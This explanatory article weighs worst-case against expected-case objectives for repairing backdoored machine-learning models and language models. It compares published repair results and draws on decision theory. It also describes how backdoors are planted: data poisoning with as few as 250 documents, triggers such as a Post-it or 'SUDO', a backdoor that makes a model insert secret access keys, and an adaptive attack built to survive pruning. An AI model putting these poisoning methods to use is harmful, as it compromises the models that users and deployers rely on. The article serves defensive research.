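# Choosing between worst-case and expected-case objectives when repairing compromised models

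## What does repairing a compromised model involve, and what does the defender not know?

A machine-learning model is in practice a large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts until the model does well on example data. Someone who can influence that data, or the weights themselves, can plant harmful behaviour in the model, and a model is compromised if someone has done this or may have. The best-studied case is the backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Ordinary testing misses a backdoor because the test inputs do not contain the trigger.

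Repairing a compromised model means changing its weights after training to remove the planted behaviour. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) lists this as "post-hoc correction", alongside methods that detect tampering and training procedures that resist it. The defender seldom knows what the attacker planted, and a repair that removes one backdoor can leave another intact. The defender therefore has to decide what counts as a good repair before knowing which attack it has to work against.

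### How a backdoor gets into a model

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, gave the standard image example. They trained a detector of US traffic signs on photographs that included doctored copies, in which a stop sign had a yellow square the size of a Post-it note added to it and was labeled as a speed-limit sign. The detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unaltered photographs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained without the doctored copies. They then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the detector classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

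In language models the trigger can be a word. One much-studied backdoor makes the model write gibberish whenever the input contains "SUDO" in angle brackets. Anthropic, whose researchers worked on the experiment, says each poisoned document consists of up to 1,000 characters from the start of an ordinary training document, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) drawn at random from the vocabulary. Gibberish is a mild harm, and the researchers chose it because it is easy to measure. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, planted a backdoor closer to a real attack, which makes a model insert a secret access key into the code it writes.

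All of these backdoors entered through poisoned training data. An attacker who trains the model for a customer can also set the weights directly. A backdoor can also arrive in a downloaded checkpoint, a saved copy of trained weights that other people build on. Gu and colleagues tested this by retraining the final layers of their compromised US sign detector on clean photographs of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The new detector got 74.9% of clean Swedish signs right but only 61.6% of those with the trigger, while a detector built without the backdoor dropped only from 72.7% to 70.2%. When the attacker had first multiplied the weights feeding the backdoor's neurons by 20, the compromised detector got 68.3% of clean signs and 45.1% of triggered signs right.

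Earlier work on language models assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training set, which for a large model means an implausible volume of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed instead stays roughly constant. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Half of the models saw about 20 tokens of text per weight; the rest, all from the two smaller sizes, saw half or double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 of the gibberish documents through the training data and ran every configuration three times. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity, roughly how improbable a piece of text is, by more than 50.

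The attack failed with 100 documents. It worked with 250 at every model size, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. The pattern also held for fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training on a finished model. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests in response to a trigger, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

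A huge and mostly clean training set therefore gives a defender little reassurance. The result is limited, though, because thirteen billion weights is far below the size of today's largest models, and the team did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

### Two simple repairs

A defender may repair a compromised model rather than train a replacement because retraining takes too long or the training data is unavailable. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) report in *Fine-Pruning* that training the image network AlexNet from scratch takes more than six days, while fine-tuning it took them under an hour. A downloaded checkpoint usually comes without its training set, and Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in a post on the forum LessWrong that a defender should assume no access to it, since an attacker can delete the poisoned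 samples after training. Even a defender who has the data would need to find the poisoned documents before retraining, because training on the same data would plant the same backdoor again.

Judging a repair requires measuring both attack success rate and clean accuracy. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Kim and colleagues, for instance, run 200 triggered prompts and count the replies that contain the attacker's target text or telltale keywords. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, untriggered inputs the model gets right. Because a language model's answers are often not simply right or wrong, benchmark scores usually replace clean accuracy. The capability loss from a repair is the useful performance the model loses on a stated benchmark. It can be negative, since some repairs raise the score.

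Fine-tuning on clean data is the simplest repair. The defender collects ordinary inputs with good outputs and resumes training from the existing weights, usually in small steps, in the hope that this removes the backdoor. Liu and colleagues tried this on three compromised networks. It completely removed a backdoor in face recognition, roughly halved the attack success rate of one in speech recognition, and barely affected one in traffic-sign detection. Their explanation is that backdoors tend to rely on neurons that are inactive on clean inputs. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, changes only the weights of neurons that some training input activates, so training on clean data leaves those neurons unchanged.

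Pruning targets those silent neurons. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, records each neuron's average activation, and deletes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active. They check clean accuracy after each deletion and stop when it falls below a set limit. The first deletions change nothing, because those neurons respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs. The next ones remove the backdoor's neurons, and the ASR drops sharply. After that, the deletions start to remove neurons the model needs. The defender can see only the clean accuracy, so they have to rely on the limit to decide when to stop, without knowing whether the backdoor is gone.

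Liu and colleagues stopped pruning once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. They also tried pruning followed by fine-tuning, a method they named fine-pruning, and this lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The ASR after each repair was as follows.

| Network | No repair | Fine-tuning | Pruning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
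| Speech recognition | 77% | 44% | 13% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 92% | 35% | 29% |

(The traffic-sign figures are high partly because any misreading of the sign counted as a success for the attacker.)

Clean fine-tuning is just as erratic on current language models. Kim and colleagues applied it, with 100 clean examples, to copies of Google's Gemma-3-4B that had different backdoors. In one copy, the prefix "Current year: 2024" made the model insult the user, and fine-tuning reduced the ASR from 100% to 0%. In another, the same prefix made the model refuse ordinary requests, and the ASR stayed at 100%. Average benchmark scores changed by little more than a point in both cases, so a defender watching only those scores could not have told which copy still had a working backdoor.

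Further training on clean text may slowly weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained models with a language-switching backdoor for at least 1,700 more steps on clean text and saw the ASR decline, at a pace that varied with how they had mixed in the poison. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, saw no effect from clean text alone, but they trained for only 20 steps, so the two findings are compatible.

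### What the defender has to go on

A defender is in the best position when they know the trigger. Kim and colleagues assume a defender who does, and who can therefore add it to any prompt, watch the planted behaviour appear, and measure the attack success rate (ASR) before and after a repair. Knowing the trigger lets the defender make targeted edits and see when a repair has failed, but it does not rule out another backdoor with a different trigger.

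Perhaps more often, someone reports a single failure. The defender has one input and one bad output, and can guess the attacker's aim from them, but can't tell which part of the input triggered the failure or which other inputs would. Hughes and colleagues studied a related case in which the defender has the weights and knows the attacker's aim, but has neither the trigger nor the training data. They planted simple backdoors in language models and tried to recover the triggers. Testing candidate tokens one at a time found single-token triggers in most of the models, but many other tokens also broke the models' refusals. Optimising a string of text to produce the bad behaviour found other strings that broke the refusals, but never the planted trigger. A method that also used the curvature of the model's response recovered the trigger 42% of the time. A defender with a real failing input is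 somewhat better off, because that input contains the trigger.

Some defenders have reason to suspect a compromise but know nothing more about it. Hughes and colleagues think defence is impossible in this case, at least against a backdoor good enough to pass ordinary audits. Models have many harmless behaviours that work like backdoors (a prompt that starts with "Respond Spanish:" gets an answer in Spanish), so a search that doesn't target a particular harm would turn up an overwhelming number of false alarms.

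That argument is strong for finding backdoors but weaker for removing them. Bouger and colleagues planted eight backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, trained the model to ignore one trigger at a time, and checked whether the other seven still worked. Unlearning the trigger that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French, but unlearning the trigger for the fixed sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French one almost unchanged. So a repair can remove a backdoor it did not target. However, all eight backdoors were made the same way, each with a three-word trigger. An unknown attacker's backdoor may have less in common with the ones a defender practises on than these eight had with each other.

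### The problem in symbols

Write r for the repair the defender picks, with "do nothing" among the options, and a for the attack: the planted behaviour, its trigger and the way it got in. The defender's loss is

L(r,a) = h × ASR(r,a) + c × K(r)

Here h is the harm of a successful attack, in money or whatever unit the defender prefers, and it should account for how often anyone is likely to use the trigger. ASR(r,a) is the attack success rate that remains when repair r is applied against attack a. K(r) is the capability lost to the repair, and c is the value the defender places on each unit lost. One possible value of a is "no backdoor", in which case the ASR is zero and any capability lost to the repair brings no security benefit.

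One of Kim and colleagues' compromised Gemma models shows how the terms trade off. It inserts the access key when the word "BadMagic" appears in a coding request. CROW, a form of fine-tuning that penalises abrupt changes between successive layers of the network, cut the ASR from 98.5% to 2.5% but lowered the average benchmark score from 66.1 to 54.0. Because the ASR fell by 0.96 and the score by 12.1 points, using CROW against this attack is better than doing nothing only if h is more than about 12.6 times c.

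The formula simplifies in at least two ways. It treats K as depending only on the repair, but CROW lowered Gemma's capability score by 5.2 to 13.1 points, depending on which of the study's six backdoors the model had. K also includes only what the chosen benchmark measures. CROW raised Gemma's rate of harmful responses by an average of 19.8 percentage points, which a capability score does not measure.

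The defender's knowledge determines which attacks a are possible. Knowing the trigger narrows them to a few, while a reported failure leaves every attack consistent with it. With no information, the list includes every attack the defender can think of.

The attacker moves first, so the backdoor is already in the weights when the defender examines the model. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the defender can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has committed. The size of that advantage depends on how much the inspection reveals. A defender who learns nothing about the attack is in the same position as if both sides had moved at once.

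The attacker may also know what repair to expect and design the attack around it, which is called an adaptive attack. Liu and colleagues built one against pruning. The attacker deletes the quiet neurons, trains the backdoor into the ones that remain, and then puts the deleted neurons back as decoys for the defender to prune. In the speech network, pruning now had to reduce clean accuracy by 55% to reach the protection that had earlier required a 4% reduction.

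The same researchers scored repairs by clean accuracy minus ASR, which is equivalent to setting h equal to c in the loss above. On the speech network, fine-tuning scored 0.555 against the ordinary attack and 0.468 against the one built to survive pruning, while fine-pruning scored 0.968 and 0.986. Fine-pruning scored higher against both attacks, so a defender choosing between these two repairs doesn't need to know which attack is present. The choice becomes hard when the better repair depends on the attack.

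If the defender knew a, the answer would be whichever r makes L(r,a) smallest. Without that knowledge there are three objectives to choose from:

- The worst-case objective, or minimax, picks the repair whose largest loss L(r,a), over a stated set of attacks called the uncertainty set, is smallest.
- The expected-case objective, or Bayesian, picks the repair with the smallest average loss Σ p(a) L(r,a), where the prior p(a) is the probability the defender assigns to each attack before seeing further evidence.
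- Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) picks the repair whose largest average loss, over a set of plausible attack distributions called the ambiguity set, is smallest.

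## How do the objectives rank the same set of repairs?

The worst-case and expected-case objectives use the same losses L(r,a) but differ in how they combine a repair's losses against many attacks into a single score. One repair dominates another if it does at least as well against every attack and better against some, and no sensible objective ranks it lower. Fine-pruning dominated fine-tuning in this way on the speech network.

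### The three formulas

*Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) describes the three rules that decision theorists have studied most. The paper is about prediction, but the same formulas apply to repairs. Under each rule, the defender picks the repair with the lowest score.

- Minimax: max over a of L(r,a)
- Expected case: Σ p(a) L(r,a)
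- Minimax regret: max over a of [L(r,a) − min over r′ of L(r′,a)]

The statistician Abraham Wald studied the first two in the 1940s, and L. J. Savage suggested the third in a 1951 review of Wald's book. Regret is the extra loss a defender suffers by not knowing the attack in advance. An attack that gets past every available repair at least 90% of the time may well determine the minimax choice, because it produces the largest losses. It has little effect on regret, because even a defender who knew about it could have done only slightly better.

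People sometimes confuse minimax with minimax regret, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), although the two lead to the same choice only in special cases. In a four-option example in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), the option that ranks first under the worst-case rule ranks last under minimax regret.

*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) points out that the repair with the smallest expected regret is always the one with the smallest expected loss, so a fourth rule that averages regret is unnecessary. To calculate regret for each attack, we subtract the loss of the best repair against that attack. This amount is the same whichever repair the defender picks, so subtracting it changes every repair's average equally.

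### Four repairs against seven attacks

*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (Wei, Liu and Zha, 2024) includes a table of repair results to which the objectives can be applied. The table covers seven versions of an 18-layer image network, each with a different backdoor. The network was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker poisoned 10% of the training images so that the network would assign any image containing the trigger to one target class. The defender had clean images equal to 5% of the training set. Because the repairs are old and the classifier is small, the results can illustrate the arithmetic but should not guide a defender's choice of repair today.

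The rules rank the repairs differently even when only four are compared. Two of these, fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning, appeared in the tests by Liu and colleagues. The other two are Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), which removes the neurons most sensitive to small changes in their weights, and Neural Cleanse (NC), which searches for a pattern that works as a trigger and, if it finds one, trains the model to ignore it.

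The table gives the ASR after each repair, in percent. Before any repair it was between 89.73% and 99.92%.

| Attack | Trigger | Fine-tuning | ANP | Fine-Pruning | NC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small fixed patch | 1.48 | 4.88 | 57.13 | 1.27 |
| Blended | Fixed pattern mixed into the whole image | 96.11 | 84.88 | 99.26 | 99.92 |
| WaNet | Slight warping of the image | 17.10 | 2.22 | 1.09 | 7.53 |
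| LF | Smooth, low-frequency pattern | 78.44 | 39.99 | 98.97 | 1.41 |
| Input-aware | Pattern generated separately for each image | 1.72 | 1.32 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| SIG | Wave pattern, added only to images of the target class | 2.37 | 36.42 | 26.20 | 98.27 |
| SSBA | Faint pattern encoded separately into each image | 74.79 | 60.17 | 83.50 | 0.58 |

Each repair has the lowest ASR of the four against at least one attack, so none dominates another. The first comparison sets h to 1 and c to 0 in the loss formula, so the loss equals the ASR. The three scores follow, with the attack that produces each maximum in brackets.

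| Repair | Average ASR (uniform prior) | Worst ASR | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 38.86 | 96.11 (Blended) | 77.03 (LF) |
| ANP | 32.84 | **84.88** (Blended) | **59.59** (SSBA) |
| Fine-Pruning | 52.31 | 99.26 (Blended) | 97.56 (LF) |
| NC | **29.96** | 99.92 (Blended) | 95.90 (SIG) |

A defender who thinks all seven attacks are equally likely picks NC. A minimax defender picks ANP and ranks NC last. A defender who minimises maximum regret also picks ANP. ANP's largest regret is on SSBA, where it leaves an ASR of 60.17% and NC leaves 0.58%. NC's largest regret is on SIG, where it leaves 98.27% and plain fine-tuning leaves 2.37%.

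### Where the disagreement comes from

NC's poor worst case comes from Blended and SIG, where the repair changed neither the ASR nor the clean accuracy. NC doesn't alter a model that it classifies as clean, according to the supplement to *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2025), so it evidently missed these two backdoors. Against the other five attacks, its average ASR is 2.31% and its worst is 7.53%.

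ANP is more even, but not very good. It leaves the LF backdoor working 40% of the time and the SSBA backdoor 60% of the time. Its advantage over NC under minimax is that Blended works 85% of the time instead of 100%, which is still little protection. The better argument for ANP is SIG, which works 36% of the time after ANP and 98% after NC. But all four repairs do worst against Blended, so the minimax choice depends only on that row and not on the other six, including SIG.

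Instead of choosing only one of the four repairs, the defender can run NC first and use another only if NC reports that it found no trigger. Wald's theory covers plans like this because it treats a rule that maps observations to actions as an option. NC leaves the Blended and SIG models unchanged, so the second repair's results on them should match those already in the table.

| Plan | Average ASR | Worst ASR |
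|---|---|---|
| NC alone | 29.96 | 99.92 |
| ANP alone | 32.84 | 84.88 |
| NC, then ANP if NC finds nothing | 18.98 | 84.88 |
| NC, then fine-tuning if NC finds nothing | 15.72 | 96.11 |

Using ANP as the fallback gives a much better average than either repair alone and the same worst case as ANP alone, so part of the original conflict between the objectives was avoidable. The objectives still rank the fallbacks differently, because fine-tuning gives the better average and ANP gives the better worst case.

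### How much the prior matters

Go back to the four single repairs. Suppose that Blended and SIG are equally likely and have a combined probability of w, and that the other five attacks share the rest equally. NC's average ASR is 99.10% on the pair and 2.31% on the rest. ANP's averages are 60.65% and 21.72%. The two repairs have the same expected ASR when

99.10w + 2.31(1 − w) = 60.65w + 21.72(1 − w)

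which gives w = 0.335. The uniform prior already gives the pair a probability of 2/7, or 0.286. Raising that by five percentage points is enough to move the expected-case choice from NC to ANP.

If w rises above about 0.53, the choice changes again, to fine-tuning, which does badly against Blended but almost eliminates SIG. So a defender who is confident that the attack is one of these two, but doesn't know which, picks different repairs under the expected-case and minimax rules, and neither is NC.

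The expected-case ranking of ANP and NC depends most on the probability of SIG. If that probability rises from 14.3% to 18.1% and the other six attacks remain equally likely, ANP overtakes NC. The probability of Blended would have to rise to 28.0% to have the same effect, because ANP is only 15 points better than NC against Blended.

A defender probably could not estimate such probabilities to within five points, but choosing the wrong repair near the switching point raises expected ASR only slightly. Under the uniform prior, NC is ahead of ANP by only 2.88 points. When the gap between the repairs is large, a rough estimate is enough. At w = 0.1, for example, NC's expected ASR is 12.0% and ANP's is 25.6%, so a small change in w would not reverse their ranking.

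### The list of attacks is also a choice

Minimax needs no probabilities, but someone has to list the attacks. Removing an attack from the list or listing one twice can change the choice of repair.

| Attacks on the list | Uniform prior | Minimax | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | NC | ANP | ANP |
| Without BadNets, WaNet, Input-aware or Blended (any one of them) | NC | ANP | ANP |
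| Without LF | ANP | ANP | ANP |
| Without SSBA | ANP | ANP | ANP |
| Without SIG | NC | ANP | NC |
| Without Blended and SIG | NC | NC | NC |
| All seven, with SIG counted twice | ANP | ANP | ANP |

Minimax is the most stable of the three here in that no single deletion changes its choice, but its score is less stable. Without Blended, ANP's worst ASR falls from 84.88% to 60.17%, so the worst-case figure a defender could promise customers depends heavily on whether that one attack is included. The attack's settings matter too. Wei and colleagues chose to mix the Blended pattern into images at 20% strength, which the supplement describes as relatively high and particularly challenging for defences. It adds that another team got different results for one repair using 10%. The attack at the 20% setting decides the whole minimax ranking.

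Averages are sensitive to how many versions of an attack the list contains. Counting SIG twice doubles its weight in the average and changes the expected-case choice to ANP, but it doesn't change any repair's worst case or largest regret. In practice, this happens when researchers publish several variants of a successful attack and a benchmark includes them all.

The seven attacks come from a public collection of 20 attacks and 32 defences, described in *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Wu, Chen and colleagues chose methods that were either classics or recently published at leading venues, and left out those that were hard to reproduce. These criteria are reasonable for a benchmark, but they don't indicate what a real attacker is likely to do. A uniform prior over the collection mostly reflects what researchers have found interesting to publish.

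A defender who knows how the model was made has a better reason to shorten the list. In the classification that Wu and colleagues use, WaNet and Input-aware require the attacker to control the training process. A defender who trained the model in-house on downloaded data can drop both, which changes none of the three rules' choices. SIG is the only one of the seven attacks whose poisoned images keep their correct labels, so it is the only one left if the defender has checked every label by hand. Fine-tuning is then the best repair under all three rules, with an ASR of 2.37%.

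Regret, unlike the other objectives, also depends on which repairs are being compared. If ANP and NC were the only two options, their largest regrets would be nearly tied, at 59.59 and 61.85. Adding fine-tuning raises NC's largest regret to 95.90 because fine-tuning does much better than NC against SIG. This happens even though NC itself hasn't changed and the defender doesn't end up choosing fine-tuning. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* notes that an option's score under minimax regret depends on all the other options.

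The objectives lead to the same choice when one repair is good enough. The conference version of *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2025) reports results for nine repairs against the same seven attacks. One is the paper's own method, D3, which pushes some of the weights as far as possible from their starting values while keeping the loss on clean images low. D3 has an average ASR below 0.5% and a worst ASR of 1.31%, and it ranks first among the nine under all three rules.

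### Adding the accuracy term

The scores so far do not include capability. Setting c equal to h adds it, with a loss of one percentage point of clean accuracy counting as much as one percentage point of ASR. The accuracy lost depends on which backdoor the model has, as it does for CROW on Gemma, so each cell of the table needs its own value for accuracy loss.

On average, these four repairs change accuracy only slightly. NC lowers it by 0.46 points and ANP by 0.35, while fine-tuning raises it by 1.06 and Fine-Pruning by 0.71. Most of the gains come from the model with the SIG backdoor, whose accuracy was only 84.48% before repair and 90.80% after fine-tuning.

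| Repair | Average loss | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 37.80 | 96.80 | 76.28 |
| ANP | 33.19 | **85.38** | **57.96** |
| Fine-Pruning | 51.60 | 99.56 | 96.28 |
| NC | **30.43** | 99.92 | 102.22 |

The winners are the same as before, and the only change in the rankings is at the bottom of the regret column, where NC falls behind Fine-Pruning. NC's regret can now exceed 100 because, against SIG, fine-tuning would have removed the backdoor and improved accuracy.

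Wei and colleagues use their own combined score, the defence effectiveness rating, which also weights the two terms equally but gives no credit for gains in accuracy. NC again has the best average rating, at 83.06 against 81.83 for ANP, and ANP again has the best worst-case rating, at 57.27 against 50.00 for NC. A repair that does nothing would also score 50.00.

Accuracy changes the choice of repair only when a point of accuracy is worth several points of ASR. Minimax regret switches from ANP to fine-tuning at about 5.2 points, and the expected-case rule switches from NC to fine-tuning at about 5.9. Minimax switches from ANP to NC only at about 30, because the small loss of accuracy from running ANP on the Blended model then outweighs the 15 points of ASR it removes, while NC leaves that model unchanged.

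A defender who doubts that anyone will use the trigger could plausibly choose a weight of 5 or 6. The possibility that the model is clean also favours repairs that preserve accuracy, but the table has no row for a clean model. NC would presumably do well on a clean model, since it makes no changes if it correctly classifies the model as clean.

### Other networks and language models

The rankings can change with the network. The supplement repeats the test with the same seven attacks and the same repairs on VGG19, another image network. NC, which had the best average on the first network, now has the worst, at 56.27%, because it returns the SIG and SSBA models unchanged and leaves Input-aware working 97% of the time. Fine-Pruning now ranks first under the uniform prior, with an average of 28.21% to fine-tuning's 29.93%. Fine-tuning ranks first under minimax, with a worst case of 86.82% to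 Fine-Pruning's 89.53%. The two are nearly tied on regret, at 16.98 for fine-tuning and 17.02 for Fine-Pruning. The rules still lead to different choices, but now between Fine-Pruning and fine-tuning, and ANP is no longer competitive under any of them.

The objectives pick the same repair in two further tests. On a set of German traffic signs, with six of the attacks, NC finds every backdoor and ranks first under every objective, with an average ASR of 1.61% and a worst case of 8.03%. The other test uses four attacks on CIFAR-10 that aim to shift every class to the next one instead of sending everything to a single target. ANP ranks first under every objective there, with a worst ASR of 2.59%.

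The same thing happens with language models. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, used five published attacks to plant backdoors in Llama-2 chat models and then tried several repairs that don't require knowing the trigger. In one of their tests, the backdoor made the 7-billion-weight model refuse ordinary requests. Leaving out the method they invented, each of the three rules picks a different repair. One of the three, quantization, stores the weights at lower precision, here 4 bits each. The ASRs, in percent, were:

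| Repair | BadNets | VPI | Sleeper | MTBA | CTBA | Average | Worst | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 68.32 | 32.84 | 18.29 | 64.02 | 34.33 | **43.56** | 68.32 | 46.39 |
| Fine-Pruning | 59.09 | 27.62 | 36.84 | 56.33 | 48.32 | 45.64 | **59.09** | 37.16 |
| CROW | 21.93 | 43.33 | 40.53 | 88.66 | 62.57 | 51.40 | 88.66 | **32.33** |

CROW has the worst average and worst-case results of the three, but the smallest regret, because it does much better than the others against BadNets and is never more than 33 points behind the best available repair. The regrets also take into account fine-tuning and plain pruning, which don't win under any rule.

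The same repair usually ranks best under both objectives, though. Li and Kim ran eight such comparisons, covering two model sizes, two kinds of planted behaviour, and defenders who could change either all of the weights or only a small add-on set. Again leaving out their own method, the repair with the lowest average differs from the one with the lowest worst case in two of the eight. Both cases involve the refusal backdoor, which the older repairs generally handled worse than the other planted behaviour.

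When their own method is included, the disagreement disappears in all eight, because that method has both the lowest average and the lowest worst case each time. It resets the weights that shift in similar ways when the defender plants practice backdoors in the model. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Locphylax, which plants known backdoors in the suspect model and then trains them away in the hope of removing the unknown one too. In tests with three trigger lengths, Locphylax has the lowest average and the lowest worst case on each of three language models. The two objectives differ only in how they rank the other repairs. On Mistral-7B, for example, distillation has the highest average ASR of the five repairs, at 60.06%, but a better worst case than two of the others, which leave one backdoor working 100% of the time.

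D3, Li and Kim's method and Locphylax are each well ahead of their rivals by any measure, but each was tested on a list of attacks that its own inventors chose. Removing a single attack from such a list changed the rankings of the older repairs, so these results are weak evidence that the choice of objective is unimportant.

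## Is it reasonable to plan for the worst case when probabilities are unknown?

Abraham Wald recommended minimax as generally reasonable when a prior "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter" (quoted in Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986, *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*). He adapted the idea from John von Neumann's game theory, as the website *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* explains. Nature replaces the human opponent, and a cautious person chooses as if it were trying to harm them.

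A defender with a suspect model only partly fits Wald's description. They don't know reliably how often each kind of backdoor occurs, but they usually have some evidence, such as where the model came from, who could have altered its training data and whether a user has reported a failure. Most classic arguments about minimax concern people who know nothing or who know the exact odds, so those arguments may not apply to this defender.

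### Changes that should not matter

The oldest alternative to minimax is the principle of insufficient reason, usually credited to Pierre-Simon Laplace. Someone with no reason to think one possibility more likely than another gives them all the same probability and minimises the average loss. The uniform prior over seven attacks was an example. Another alternative is L. J. Savage's minimax regret, which, like minimax, needs no probabilities.

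The mathematician John Milnor compared rules of this kind by their axioms, meaning conditions that a sensible rule might have to satisfy. *Games Against Nature* first appeared as a RAND memorandum (Milnor, 1951) and was published in 1954. Several of its axioms describe changes to a problem that should not affect the choice.

A made-up example shows the difficulty. Repair r1 has losses of 2 against attack A and 8 against attack B, while repair r2 has losses of 6 and 5. The table shows which repair each rule selects in this problem and after each of three separate changes. The first change lists B twice, as two variants with the same losses. The second adds 3 to the loss from attack A under every repair, for an unavoidable expense such as the cost of notifying customers. The third adds a repair r3 with losses of 10 against A and 1 against B.

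| Rule | Original problem | B listed twice | 3 added under A | r3 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | r1 | **r2** | r1 | r1 |
| Minimax | r2 | r2 | **r1** | r2 |
| Minimax regret | r1 | r1 | r1 | **r2** |

Each rule fails one test. Minimax switches from r2 to r1 when A becomes more expensive, because r2's worst loss rises from 6 to 9 while r1's worst loss, which occurs under B, stays at 8. That makes sense for a company that could survive a total loss of 8 but not of 9. For anyone else, the extra cost is no reason to prefer either repair, since they pay it whichever one they choose. The defender could exclude unavoidable costs by subtracting the smallest loss that any repair achieves against each attack, but this turns minimax into minimax regret, which fails a different test.

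Equal probabilities fail when B appears twice, just as counting SIG twice changed the expected-case choice earlier. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, argues that this is a weak objection, because every plausible rule has the same problem. His proof is short. Here it is with his payoffs turned into losses:

1. A defender who knows nothing about two attacks should rank a repair with losses (1,2) equal to one with losses (2,1).
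2. If splitting an attack in two makes no difference, the repairs still rank equal when their losses become (1,2,2) and (2,1,1).
3. Add a repair with losses (1,1,2). These are the losses of the (2,1,1) repair in a different order, so these two repairs rank equal.
4. The new repair must then also rank equal to (1,2,2). But it dominates that repair, because it does better against the middle attack and no worse against the others.

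Any rule must violate one of the assumptions. Minimax violates dominance because it gives both repairs in step 4 the same score, their worst loss of 2. Comparing second-worst losses would break the tie, but Gustafsson notes that the resulting rule is again sensitive to split attacks.

He suggests counting two possibilities as different only if some possible option would have different outcomes in them, and admits that this would probably make the list extremely long. It would be extremely long for backdoors, because for almost any two similar variants, some conceivable repair would stop one and miss the other. A defender with evidence has less need of such a principle. For example, checking the labels by hand or training the model in-house gives them grounds for assigning unequal probabilities to attacks.

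### When a new repair changes the choice

Adding fine-tuning to the earlier comparison raised NC's largest regret but did not change the choice. Here, adding r3 reverses the choice between r1 and r2.

| Repair | Losses (A, B) | Regrets without r3 | Regrets with r3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 2, 8 | 0, 3 | 0, 7 |
| r2 | 6, 5 | 4, 0 | 4, 4 |
| r3 | 10, 1 | – | 8, 0 |

Adding r3 lowers the smallest achievable loss against B from 5 to 1, so r1's regret against B rises from 3 to 7. The largest regret of r2 stays at 4.

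One argument for the switch is that the new repair, r3, shows that most of r1's loss against B was avoidable, which matters to someone who will have to defend the decision later. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommends the regret rule for elected politicians for that reason. But only someone who knew that the attack was B could have avoided the loss by using r3. The existence of r3 isn't evidence that B is likely, and it doesn't make r1 any worse.

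The problem grows with the number of repairs. Researchers keep publishing new ones, and any that works well against a single attack can reverse the choice between two others. A company selling r2 could publish r3 to cause such a reversal. If researchers had a specialised repair for every attack, each with a loss close to zero against its own attack, regret would be almost the same as loss, and minimax regret would pick the same repair as minimax.

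This is a fault when a defender uses the rule to choose among all the repairs in the literature. It matters less if the defender sets the list of candidates in advance and includes only repairs they could run today. Even then, a narrow repair that nobody would choose for an unknown attack can determine which of the others ranks first, so it is worth checking whether the choice stays the same without it.

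### Savage's axioms and Ellsberg's urn

The best-known argument for the expected-case rule, from a 1954 book by Savage, doesn't require observed frequencies. It starts from postulates about how a rational person chooses between gambles. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) sets these out. The person can rank all the options consistently and rejects dominated ones. The size of a prize doesn't affect which event they would rather bet on. If two options have the same result in some situation, that result doesn't affect the choice between them, which Savage called the sure-thing principle. Together with a few more technical postulates, these imply that the person acts as if they had probabilities and maximised expected utility. On this view, a defender who says they have no probabilities would reveal some by choosing consistently.

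Minimax violates the sure-thing principle, because adding an attack that causes the same loss under every repair can change how it ranks the repairs. Suppose the defender adds an attack C that causes a loss of 10 whichever repair they use. Minimax ranked r2 above r1 before, but now ranks them equally because both have a worst loss of 10.

Daniel Ellsberg's counterexample uses an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random, and the four bets pay as follows.

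| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg found that people often prefer I to II and IV to III. No probabilities can justify both choices. Preferring I to II means treating red as more likely than black. III and IV pay the same on yellow, so preferring IV to III means treating black as more likely than red. Ordinary minimax can't explain the choices either, because the worst result of every bet is $0.

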